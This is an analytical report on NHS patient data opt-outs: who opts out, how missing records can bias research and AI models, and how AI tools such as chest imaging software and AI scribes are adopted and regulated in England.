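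Deliberation is also a limited forecast of how the public will respond, because 18 hours of discussion makes participants unlike patients who hear about a scheme from a headline.

### What an opt-out count measures

An opt-out count covers the whole population and records a choice that affects how people's data is used. But people can opt out only if they know that they can, and in Understanding Patient Data's May 2026 poll, 36% of people did not know and 21% were unsure. The count also accumulates over time and still includes anyone who objected to care.data in 2014 and never withdrew the objection, so a rate that stays level for years does not show that opinion has stayed the same.

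In the same poll, 27% of respondents believed they had opted out of sharing their health data, but the official opt-out rate at the end of May was 5.62%. The figures are not fully comparable, because the poll covered the whole UK and respondents may have been thinking of a type 1 opt-out or another scheme. Even so, many people must be mistaken about their own status, and some probably think they are protected by an opt-out they never registered.

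Understanding Patient Data found that people who said they had opted out were more confident than average in the NHS's data security (64% against 52%) and more likely to use the NHS App. It concluded that opting out often reflects informed caution and a wish for control. That may be true, but judging by the official rate, only about a fifth of this group had registered a national opt-out. Women in the poll also reported fewer opt-outs than men, whereas official figures show more among women. The finding may therefore apply mainly to people who think they have opted out, rather than to those who have registered.

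### Why broad support has not prevented revolts

A mass opt-out can happen even when a poll finds that 89% of people are comfortable with the use of their health data. If the other 11% of UK adults are uncomfortable, that is roughly six million people. In June 2021, as protests against the GP data scheme grew, only a little over 2% of patients opted out.

Polls also leave out the details that people object to. Someone who agrees that the NHS should use data to improve care has not agreed to a six-week deadline, a particular American supplier or an opt-out that does not work. Such details could win over or put off many of the 49% whose comfort depends on the situation.

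Many people also assume that their record is more private than it is. In NHS England's survey, about two-thirds did not want anyone who was not treating them to see their medical records. Nearly nine in ten were happy for the NHS to use their data to help others, but this often requires analysts to look at records. Large majorities wanted to be told about new uses, and 59% wanted to be told even if the NHS had only bought software to help report national rates of illness. The National Data Guardian's *Can communications create reasonable expectations about uses of health and care data?* describes research in which people generally supported uses that benefit the public, but many did not know that these uses are routine and were surprised to find out.

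People who are surprised by how NHS patient data is used usually find out through the news. Understanding Patient Data and the consultancy Portland analysed 1,329 articles and estimated that stories about the risks of health data reached audiences 110 times larger than stories about the benefits. The estimate compares total monthly visitors to whole websites, such as the Daily Mail's and those of trade publications, rather than the number of people who read the articles. It is believable that stories about risks reached more people, but not that they reached 110 times more.

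News can change behaviour without changing opinion much. Among people who remembered stories about Palantir, 35% said the stories had made them more supportive of using patient data and 33% said they had not. But 41% said they were now more likely to opt out or stay opted out, against 29% who said the opposite. These answers should be treated with caution. The same poll took place three weeks after ministers told Parliament that UK Biobank volunteers' data had been on sale online, yet 43% of those who remembered news about UK Biobank said it had made them more supportive. Some may have remembered a different story, and others were perhaps expressing goodwill towards the charity.

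People can also be less cautious in practice than in surveys. Only 35% of adults trust big technology companies to keep personal data safe, but King's Health Partners (2026) found that 15% of the public had used an AI chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. People choose to ask a chatbot and get an answer at once, whereas a national scheme takes their records by default and any benefit usually goes to somebody else.

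Polls of the public also leave out GPs, whose representatives did more than opt-outs to stop care.data and Foresight.

A well-run scheme can keep opt-outs low even when it informs every patient. Salford, in Greater Manchester, wrote to all its patients before linking GP and hospital records, and fewer than 0.2% of nearly 250,000 people opted out, according to Lewis and Hardelid (2020), in *National data opt out programme*. This was a local system, though, and patients might respond differently to a letter about a national one.

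### Who opts out

On 23 June 2026 the national opt-out rate was 5.7%, with rates of 6.4% among women and 5.0% among men. London's rate is about 7%. Tazare and colleagues found that rates in 2021 were lowest among children under ten (1.4%) and people aged 90 or over (2.8%).

Some local differences may reflect decisions by GPs. Piel, Parkes and colleagues (*The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data*, 2018) found 24 practices where more than half of the patients had opted out as of December 2017, including a few with rates above 90%. They thought it very unlikely that so many people had each made the request. Those objections carried over into the national opt-out. In Oldham, which had the highest rate in England in 2021, 10.1% had opted out by December 2018, so most of its opt-outs came before the protest against the GP data scheme.

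The best figures on opt-outs by ethnicity come from NHS Digital's analysis of hospital outpatients in 2015–16, cited by Piel and colleagues. In that analysis, the opt-out rate was 4.6% for Black patients, 2.9% for White patients and 1.9% for Asian patients. Tazare and colleagues could not update these figures because the NHS does not publish opt-outs by ethnicity.

Researchers disagree about whether opt-out rates vary with deprivation. Piel and colleagues found fewer opt-outs in the most deprived areas. Hutchings (2023), in *Questions of trust?*, found that the rate was about a third higher in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived. Tazare and colleagues found no clear pattern, and medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) calls the rates "broadly flat". Part of the disagreement may come from how deprivation was measured, since Tazare and colleagues used the postcode of the GP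 practice, which may not reflect where its patients live. With a national rate near 5.4%, a gap of a third is also only about 1.5 percentage points, which some might call flat.

If richer areas do opt out more, opt-outs show the opposite pattern to opinion. The Independent reported that 39% of the lowest socio-economic group in the Health Foundation's 2024 survey were unwilling to share their data to develop AI for the NHS, compared with 16% of the highest. Hutchings suggests that poorer people may know less about data sharing and their choices. If so, the official opt-out count would miss many of the people who object most.

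There is least evidence on how opting out varies with health. NHS Digital compared hospital statistics for 2017–18 before and after removing opt-outs, including totals for each group of diagnoses. The comparison can show how many hospital stays for, say, heart disease drop out of the data, but not whether a link between two conditions has changed. It also leaves out people who never went to hospital. Tazare and colleagues cite a survey in which people with experience of mental illness were more willing than others to share their data.

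### What missing people do to research

Lewis and Hardelid calculated how much opt-outs could distort statistics on births. In Oldham, about 10% of people had opted out and the published share of babies with a very low birth weight was 1.2%. The true figure would be 1.1% if none of the mothers who had opted out had such a baby, and 11.2% if all of them did. The upper figure is only a theoretical limit. In Bradford City, where 0.3% had opted out, the same calculation gave a range of 2.2% to 2.5%.

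Statisticians can often fill gaps in data by looking at similar people. If a patient's weight is missing, for example, they can estimate it from patients of similar age and blood pressure. An opt-out removes the whole record, so they have nothing to match. They could count under-represented groups more heavily, but they would need much more detail about who had opted out than the NHS publishes.

Bias from opt-outs may matter most in studies of small areas. Piel and colleagues gave the example of aircraft noise around Heathrow, where an earlier study had found more strokes and heart disease in the noisiest neighbourhoods. Those neighbourhoods also had larger ethnic minority populations. If opt-out rates differ by neighbourhood and ethnicity, a new study could make the noise look more or less harmful than it is.

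medConfidential replies that the damage is always hypothetical. It says that the national cancer registry predicted a catastrophe from opt-outs that never came, and that projects which look for damage and find none rarely publish the result. The group is right that Lewis and Hardelid, like Tazare and colleagues, relied on invented scenarios. Studies of a large GP research database up to May 2021 also found that it still matched the population well by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. However, those studies came before the rise in opt-outs, and a database can match the population on those four measures and still have too few people with a particular illness. So far the evidence suggests little harm to national research, but it cannot rule out harm in places or groups with high opt-out rates.

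Developers of medical AI already work with these gaps. *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation* describes a dataset of London eye patients, intended for diagnosing retinal diseases, that excludes everyone who had opted out. The dataset's documentation lists this as a limitation and puts London's opt-out rate at about 7%.

### A worked example of opt-out bias

Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of a group of 10,000 people have opted out, and that those who opted out are twice as likely as the rest to have a certain condition.

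| | People | With the condition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opted out | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |
| In the dataset | 8,500 | 850 | 10% |
| Whole group | 10,000 | 1,150 | 11.5% |

Researchers see only the 8,500 people in the dataset, so they record a rate of 10% when the true rate is 11.5%. An AI model trained on the dataset would predict about 1,000 cases in the whole group instead of 1,150, understating the risk by about 13%. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, because they would also leave out the people who opted out.

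The error is the share of people who opt out multiplied by the difference in rates between them and everyone else, here 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 percentage points. If both groups had the same rate, the error would be zero. If people who opted out were healthier than the rest, the model would overstate the risk.

The 60,000 people who opted out in the months before August 2026 make up about 0.1% of England's 57 million. If they were twice as likely as other people to have the condition, leaving them out would cause an error of about 0.01 percentage points, which is too small to matter. At the full national opt-out rate of 5.7%, the same assumption gives an error of nearly 0.6 points, and a model would understate the risk by about 5%.

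But if all 60,000 belonged to one community of 400,000 people, 15% of that community would have opted out, as in the example. A hospital that serves such a community could check a model's predictions against its own doctors' diagnoses before relying on the model.

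## Which AI tools the NHS uses, and who oversees them

Gaps in NHS records matter to anyone who trains a model on them, but NHS staff mostly use AI that companies trained before selling it. Officials tend to credit trust when such tools spread. According to the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report* from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, the innovations that changed healthcare most were those that had earned people's confidence. The claim is hard to test, because people also come to trust things that work. It is easier to check whether mistrust has kept particular tools out of use.

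### What staff use now

Hospitals have used AI longest on scans. In 2025, 75% of UK radiology departments used it, most often to mark features for a radiologist to look at, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. So did 81% of cancer centres, mainly to outline tumours and organs for an oncologist to check before radiotherapy. The largest national programme is for chest scans. In 2023 NHS England gave 66 trusts £21 million for software that looks for signs of lung cancer and other disease, and in June 2026 ministers promised £20 million to extend it to every trust by 2029.

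AI scribes, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, record a consultation and draft the notes or a letter. In March 2026, hospitals in Leicester and Northamptonshire agreed a four-year contract that covers more than 10,000 clinicians and about 2.5 million outpatient appointments a year (IT Brief UK's *NHS trusts launch major AI voice rollout for clinicians* (2026)). NHS England is supporting a national rollout that starts with outpatient clinics.

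Office assistants have the widest reach. NHS England announced in *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* that 505,000 staff would get Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts documents and analyses data, by October 2026. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* valued the deal at roughly £120 million, or about £240 a person.

Foresight is the clearest example of a tool that needed national linked records, and it remains paused.

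| Tool | Scale | Patient data it needs | Approval route | Public dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest imaging software | About half of England's trusts, June 2026 | The patient's own scan | Medical device rules, then each trust's checks | Little |
| AI scribes | Over 10,000 clinicians in one contract | The conversation, sometimes the patient's record | Supplier's own declaration on an NHS register, then each trust's checks | Doctors' bodies object to light regulation |
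| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 505,000 staff planned | Whatever staff put into letters and documents | National contract | Little |
| Foresight | Trained on 57 million people's records, never used in care | Linked GP, hospital and vaccination records | A 2020 agreement for COVID-19 research | GPs' leaders obtained a pause |

### One patient's record or everyone's

The table fits the hypothesis that a tool working on one patient's record for direct care is easier to introduce than a model trained on everybody's records. The law is part of the reason. A hospital can rely on implied consent when it runs software on a patient's X-ray to help treat her, so it needs no section 251 approval or secure data environment, and the national data opt-out does not apply. The patient can also see what the software is for. The maker trained the X-ray software on many other people's scans too, but did so before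 the hospital bought it.

Streams was a direct-care app, but the Royal Free still broke data protection law by sending DeepMind patient records long before any clinician needed them. The Federated Data Platform connects the records of whole hospitals and has drawn more protest than any AI tool, yet ministers extended its contract to 2029. The first version of Foresight, trained on the records of more than 700,000 London patients, caused no comparable dispute.

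A tool for direct care can also stall without public protest. NHS England minutes (2026) show that a tool for drafting discharge summaries, developed under the FDP programme, still lacked its data protection assessment in January. Officials blamed the project's complexity and staff shortages over Christmas.

Patients may also accept the direct-care tools less than they appear to, because many do not know about them. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, asked the regional imaging networks in the chest programme how they would inform patients. Four networks planned posters, leaflets or media publicity, and one was considering writing to patients directly. Two had no plans to tell patients, and another would do so only if a patient asked. No rule required the networks to do more, although the National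 Data Guardian's "no surprises" principle seems to call for it.

### Other reasons for slow adoption

The chest programme is a good test of the rival explanations because it had money, ministers' support and little opposition, and it still ran late. NHS England expected trusts to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the software that December. In the three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely, trusts signed contracts four to ten months late. The software was in use at 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025.

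Procurement caused some of the delay. Sixteen companies bid to the networks in the study, and only two won contracts. Some unsuccessful bidders challenged the decisions, a few through lawyers. Panel members said they lacked the knowledge to compare bids and that the bids contained too much technical paperwork.

Older IT and local rules also took up time. Radiology departments store scans on different systems, so engineers often had to connect the software separately at each trust. Each trust also had its own safety and data protection forms, and many could not or would not accept one completed elsewhere. Some committees met infrequently. Where a trust had no project manager, clinicians and IT staff did the work on top of their ordinary jobs.

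Complete public confidence would have removed none of these obstacles, so mistrust was not what held back the chest programme. Ramsay and colleagues interviewed staff and suppliers, not patients, so they would probably have missed quiet public unease. But they would have heard about protests, and the closest thing they reported was senior clinicians' concern about who would be held responsible for a missed diagnosis.

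The same IT problem affects other tools. NHS England will favour scribes that work inside a hospital's electronic record over standalone ones, according to Digital Health's *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*. Hospitals with poor record systems will probably wait longer for them. The government is also building a shared cloud platform to set up AI screening trials faster (the UK government's *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening*).

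Cost seems to matter less than staff time. The Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) describes the chest software's implementation costs as modest for a radiology department, though trusts had kept incomplete records of them. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

Weak evidence has not slowed the adoption of AI tools much. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at five English trusts, in which software moved X-rays that looked abnormal to the front of the radiologists' queue. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients did not receive a lung cancer diagnosis any sooner. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue for X-rays requested by GPs. The paper came out in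 March 2026, and ministers announced the national rollout three months later. The announcement describes a different use for the software, as a second pair of eyes, but the Nuffield Trust's evaluators found that the hospitals they studied were using it to reorder the queue.

The evidence on scribes is also limited. In November 2026, when the national rollout was already under way, Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* still described scribes' effects on cost and safety as not well understood.

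### How scribes fell outside device law

AI scribes spread before anyone had settled whether medical device law, which can delay a tool's use, applied to them. In June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's chief clinical information officer, wrote to NHS technology leaders and told the NHS to stop using scribes that did not meet national standards. Tech Monitor reported that several of these were already in widespread clinical use. Patient Safety Learning (2025) quotes his warning that liability would fall on the trust, the GP practice or "individual clinicians".

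At that time any scribe that summarised a consultation had to be registered as at least a Class I medical device, according to SSLMCs, a body representing local GPs. Manufacturers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk category, declare their own compliance with the rules. Devices in higher classes need a certificate from an independent approved body. In January 2026 NHS England (2026) opened a register of scribe suppliers, who also certify their own compliance.

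The MHRA changed the position on 29 July 2026. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) states that a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to check. It becomes one if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself. The classification depends on the purpose the manufacturer gives the scribe, including in advertising. The MHRA gives the example of two scribes with identical functions, one of which is a device only because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

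The Royal College of Physicians, which represents hospital doctors, objected that an AI scribe selects which parts of a conversation to record, and so influences treatment decisions. If a scribe leaves out a patient's remark that an antibiotic once gave her a rash, and a doctor who is running late approves the note, the next doctor may prescribe the same drug. The college warned that failures now could lead to tighter restrictions later. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported similar dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who said that doctors are not trained to judge these products.

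The MHRA's position is defensible, since a summary that a clinician checks is closer to a secretary's work than to a diagnosis. The exemption also removes less scrutiny than it might seem to, because nobody outside the company examined a Class I scribe before sale. But manufacturers of registered devices must report serious incidents to the MHRA, and makers of exempt scribes do not have to. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) tells trust boards to fill this gap themselves. Their contracts should let them audit a scribe and deal with changes when the supplier updates the AI model. Clinicians remain responsible for every note.

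AI scribes became common even though many suppliers did not meet a rule, and the regulator then relaxed it. Medical device law may be a greater obstacle for tools that act with less supervision or that their makers update often.

### Who can stop a system

Several bodies share oversight of AI in the NHS. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers medical devices, the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, and the Health Research Authority oversees clinical trials of AI. Hospitals and practices are responsible for the tools they choose.

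| Body | What it can do | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA | Require registration or certification, and take unsafe devices off the market | Found that DeepMind should have registered Streams, which stayed in use |
| ICO | Order an organisation to stop using data, and fine it | Ordered no halt to Streams or Foresight |
| National Data Guardian | Advise, but not give orders | Stopped nothing alone, though ministers made her approval a condition of GPDPR |
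| NHS England | Withhold national data and funding, and issue instructions to trusts | Paused Foresight and told the NHS to halt non-compliant scribes |
| NHS trusts | Refuse a tool or switch it off | The Royal Free retired Streams |
| GP practices | Refuse a tool, or a request for data that has no legal order behind it | Obtained the Foresight pause through the BMA and the RCGP, without a legal right to it |

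The bodies with the strongest legal powers have stopped the fewest systems. Foresight stopped because NHS England held the data and GPs' leaders objected. Much of the oversight therefore depends on NHS England's judgement, although NHS England also promotes the tools. Its July 2026 plan, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, includes an AI triage tool in the NHS App, due to reach every user of the app by April 2028. The published evidence for the tool is a trial at one GP practice in Sussex, where phone queues fell by 29%.

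The Department of Health and Social Care already runs the MHRA, the agency that regulates medical devices. If Parliament abolishes NHS England, the same department will promote AI in the NHS, control the national data and run the regulator.

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls usually want change, so the figure shows discontent among people with an interest in the subject, not among the general public.

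The commission reported on 10 September 2026. Its main proposal, described in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), is to authorise new AI models in stages. A hospital would first use a model under close supervision, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as the model was in use, and the public could look up safety problems.

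HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the commission wants fines for manufacturers who break the rules and closer checks on some self-declared Class I products. It also wants contracts to divide responsibility between supplier and hospital, so that frontline staff do not carry most of it. This would help the doctor who approved the faulty note if the new rules covered scribes. The proposals have no legal force, and the government has promised a response but set no date.

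Hospitals in their current state will find continuous monitoring difficult. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) found that only eight of 11 networks had submitted any of the baseline figures that the chest programme required from before the software was introduced. The Nuffield Trust's evaluators were surprised that many trusts were so poorly equipped to measure the software's effect, and that NHS England had apparently not considered this when choosing which trusts to fund.

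### What each safeguard costs

Almost every safeguard on patient data followed a dispute. Few of these safeguards have a published cost, so the last column of this table mostly describes the kind of cost rather than the amount.

| Safeguard | Dispute that made it necessary | Law or policy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 opt-out | care.data | Policy, from a minister's promise | Practice staff's time; GP records missing from national collections |
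| National data opt-out | care.data and its failed type 2 opt-out | Policy | 5.7% of patients missing from much research |
| Limits on who may receive national data | Release of hospital data to actuaries | Law, Care Act 2014 | Some companies lose access; more checks on applicants |
| National Data Guardian | care.data | Law since 2018 | Time for consultation |
| Invented patients, or section 251 approval, for testing software | Streams | Law of confidentiality, as Caldicott and the ICO read it | Longer development |
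| Secure data environments | Past data releases, then GPDPR | Policy | Output checks, which would take over 80 staff if UK Biobank did them all by hand |
| Approval by the BMA, the RCGP and the National Data Guardian | GPDPR | Policy, from a minister's letter | No collection more than five years after the planned start |
| NHS England's advisers review each project using pandemic GP data | Foresight | Policy | Universities had to revise most of their applications |
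| Fewer supplier engineers with access to identifiable data | The FDP | Policy, though the law requires a risk assessment | Approvals, audits and more work for NHS engineers |
| A clinician checks every AI-written note | Non-compliant scribes | Policy | Some of the time that the scribe saves |

Most of these safeguards are policy, so a minister could weaken them without asking Parliament. They mainly burden researchers and NHS bodies that want to reuse records, while a company selling finished software for direct care avoids most of that burden. The NHS may therefore find it easier to buy a model trained on patients in another country than to train one on its own patients, even where its own model would suit them better.

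The safeguards also differ in how much they protect patients relative to their drawbacks. Checking outputs protects every patient in a dataset, including those who have never heard of it. The national data opt-out removes a patient's whole record from research but leaves their data in the FDP.

### The harm done by delay

Supporters of faster adoption argue that caution also harms patients, though these patients are harder to identify than the victims of a data breach. For example, a patient whose cancer was missed never learns that a better model could have been built and would have caught it. The best evidence for the supporters' case comes from the pandemic, when quick access to GP records helped the RECOVERY trial show that dexamethasone saves lives.

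Nobody appears to have estimated how many patients were harmed because mistrust delayed a data scheme. The available figures only cover the expected benefits of technology. NHS England expects its £10 billion technology programme to bring £41 billion in benefits over ten years, or about £4 billion a year if spread evenly. That is not a good estimate of what a year's delay costs, because the programme includes cyber security and online appointments, which no dispute over patient data has held up.

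NHS England also cites a study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, which found that giving AI scribes to 11,000 emergency clinicians could allow more than 9,000 extra consultations a day. That is less than one extra patient per clinician, which is plausible, but it assumes that clinicians would spend the saved time on new patients and that departments would have the rooms, tests and beds to treat them.

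For chest X-rays, ministers claim in the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, against eight days "for the most complex cases previously". That compares an average with the hardest cases, so it doesn't show how much time the software saved. The randomised trial is a better guide. If moving urgent X-rays up the queue does not bring diagnosis forward, a year's delay in introducing the software probably did lung cancer patients little harm. The software might help more by catching what a radiologist misses. In the trial, it disagreed with the radiologist's report on 28,261 X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in 6,750 of them. A disagreement can also mean that the software was wrong, so this figure doesn't establish whether it helps more in this way.

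Patients wait too long for scan results, mainly because there are too few radiologists. Nearly one million results in England took more than a month, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*. The UK needs about 2,300 more radiologists, and the Royal College of Radiologists finds that AI is not yet reducing their workload overall. Easier access to national records would do little to reduce these delays in the short term.

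Nobody can say how much the Foresight pause has harmed patients, because the researchers have published no measure of the national model's accuracy. But the pause has lasted eighteen months, whereas consulting the GPs' advisory group in 2023 would probably have taken a few months at most.
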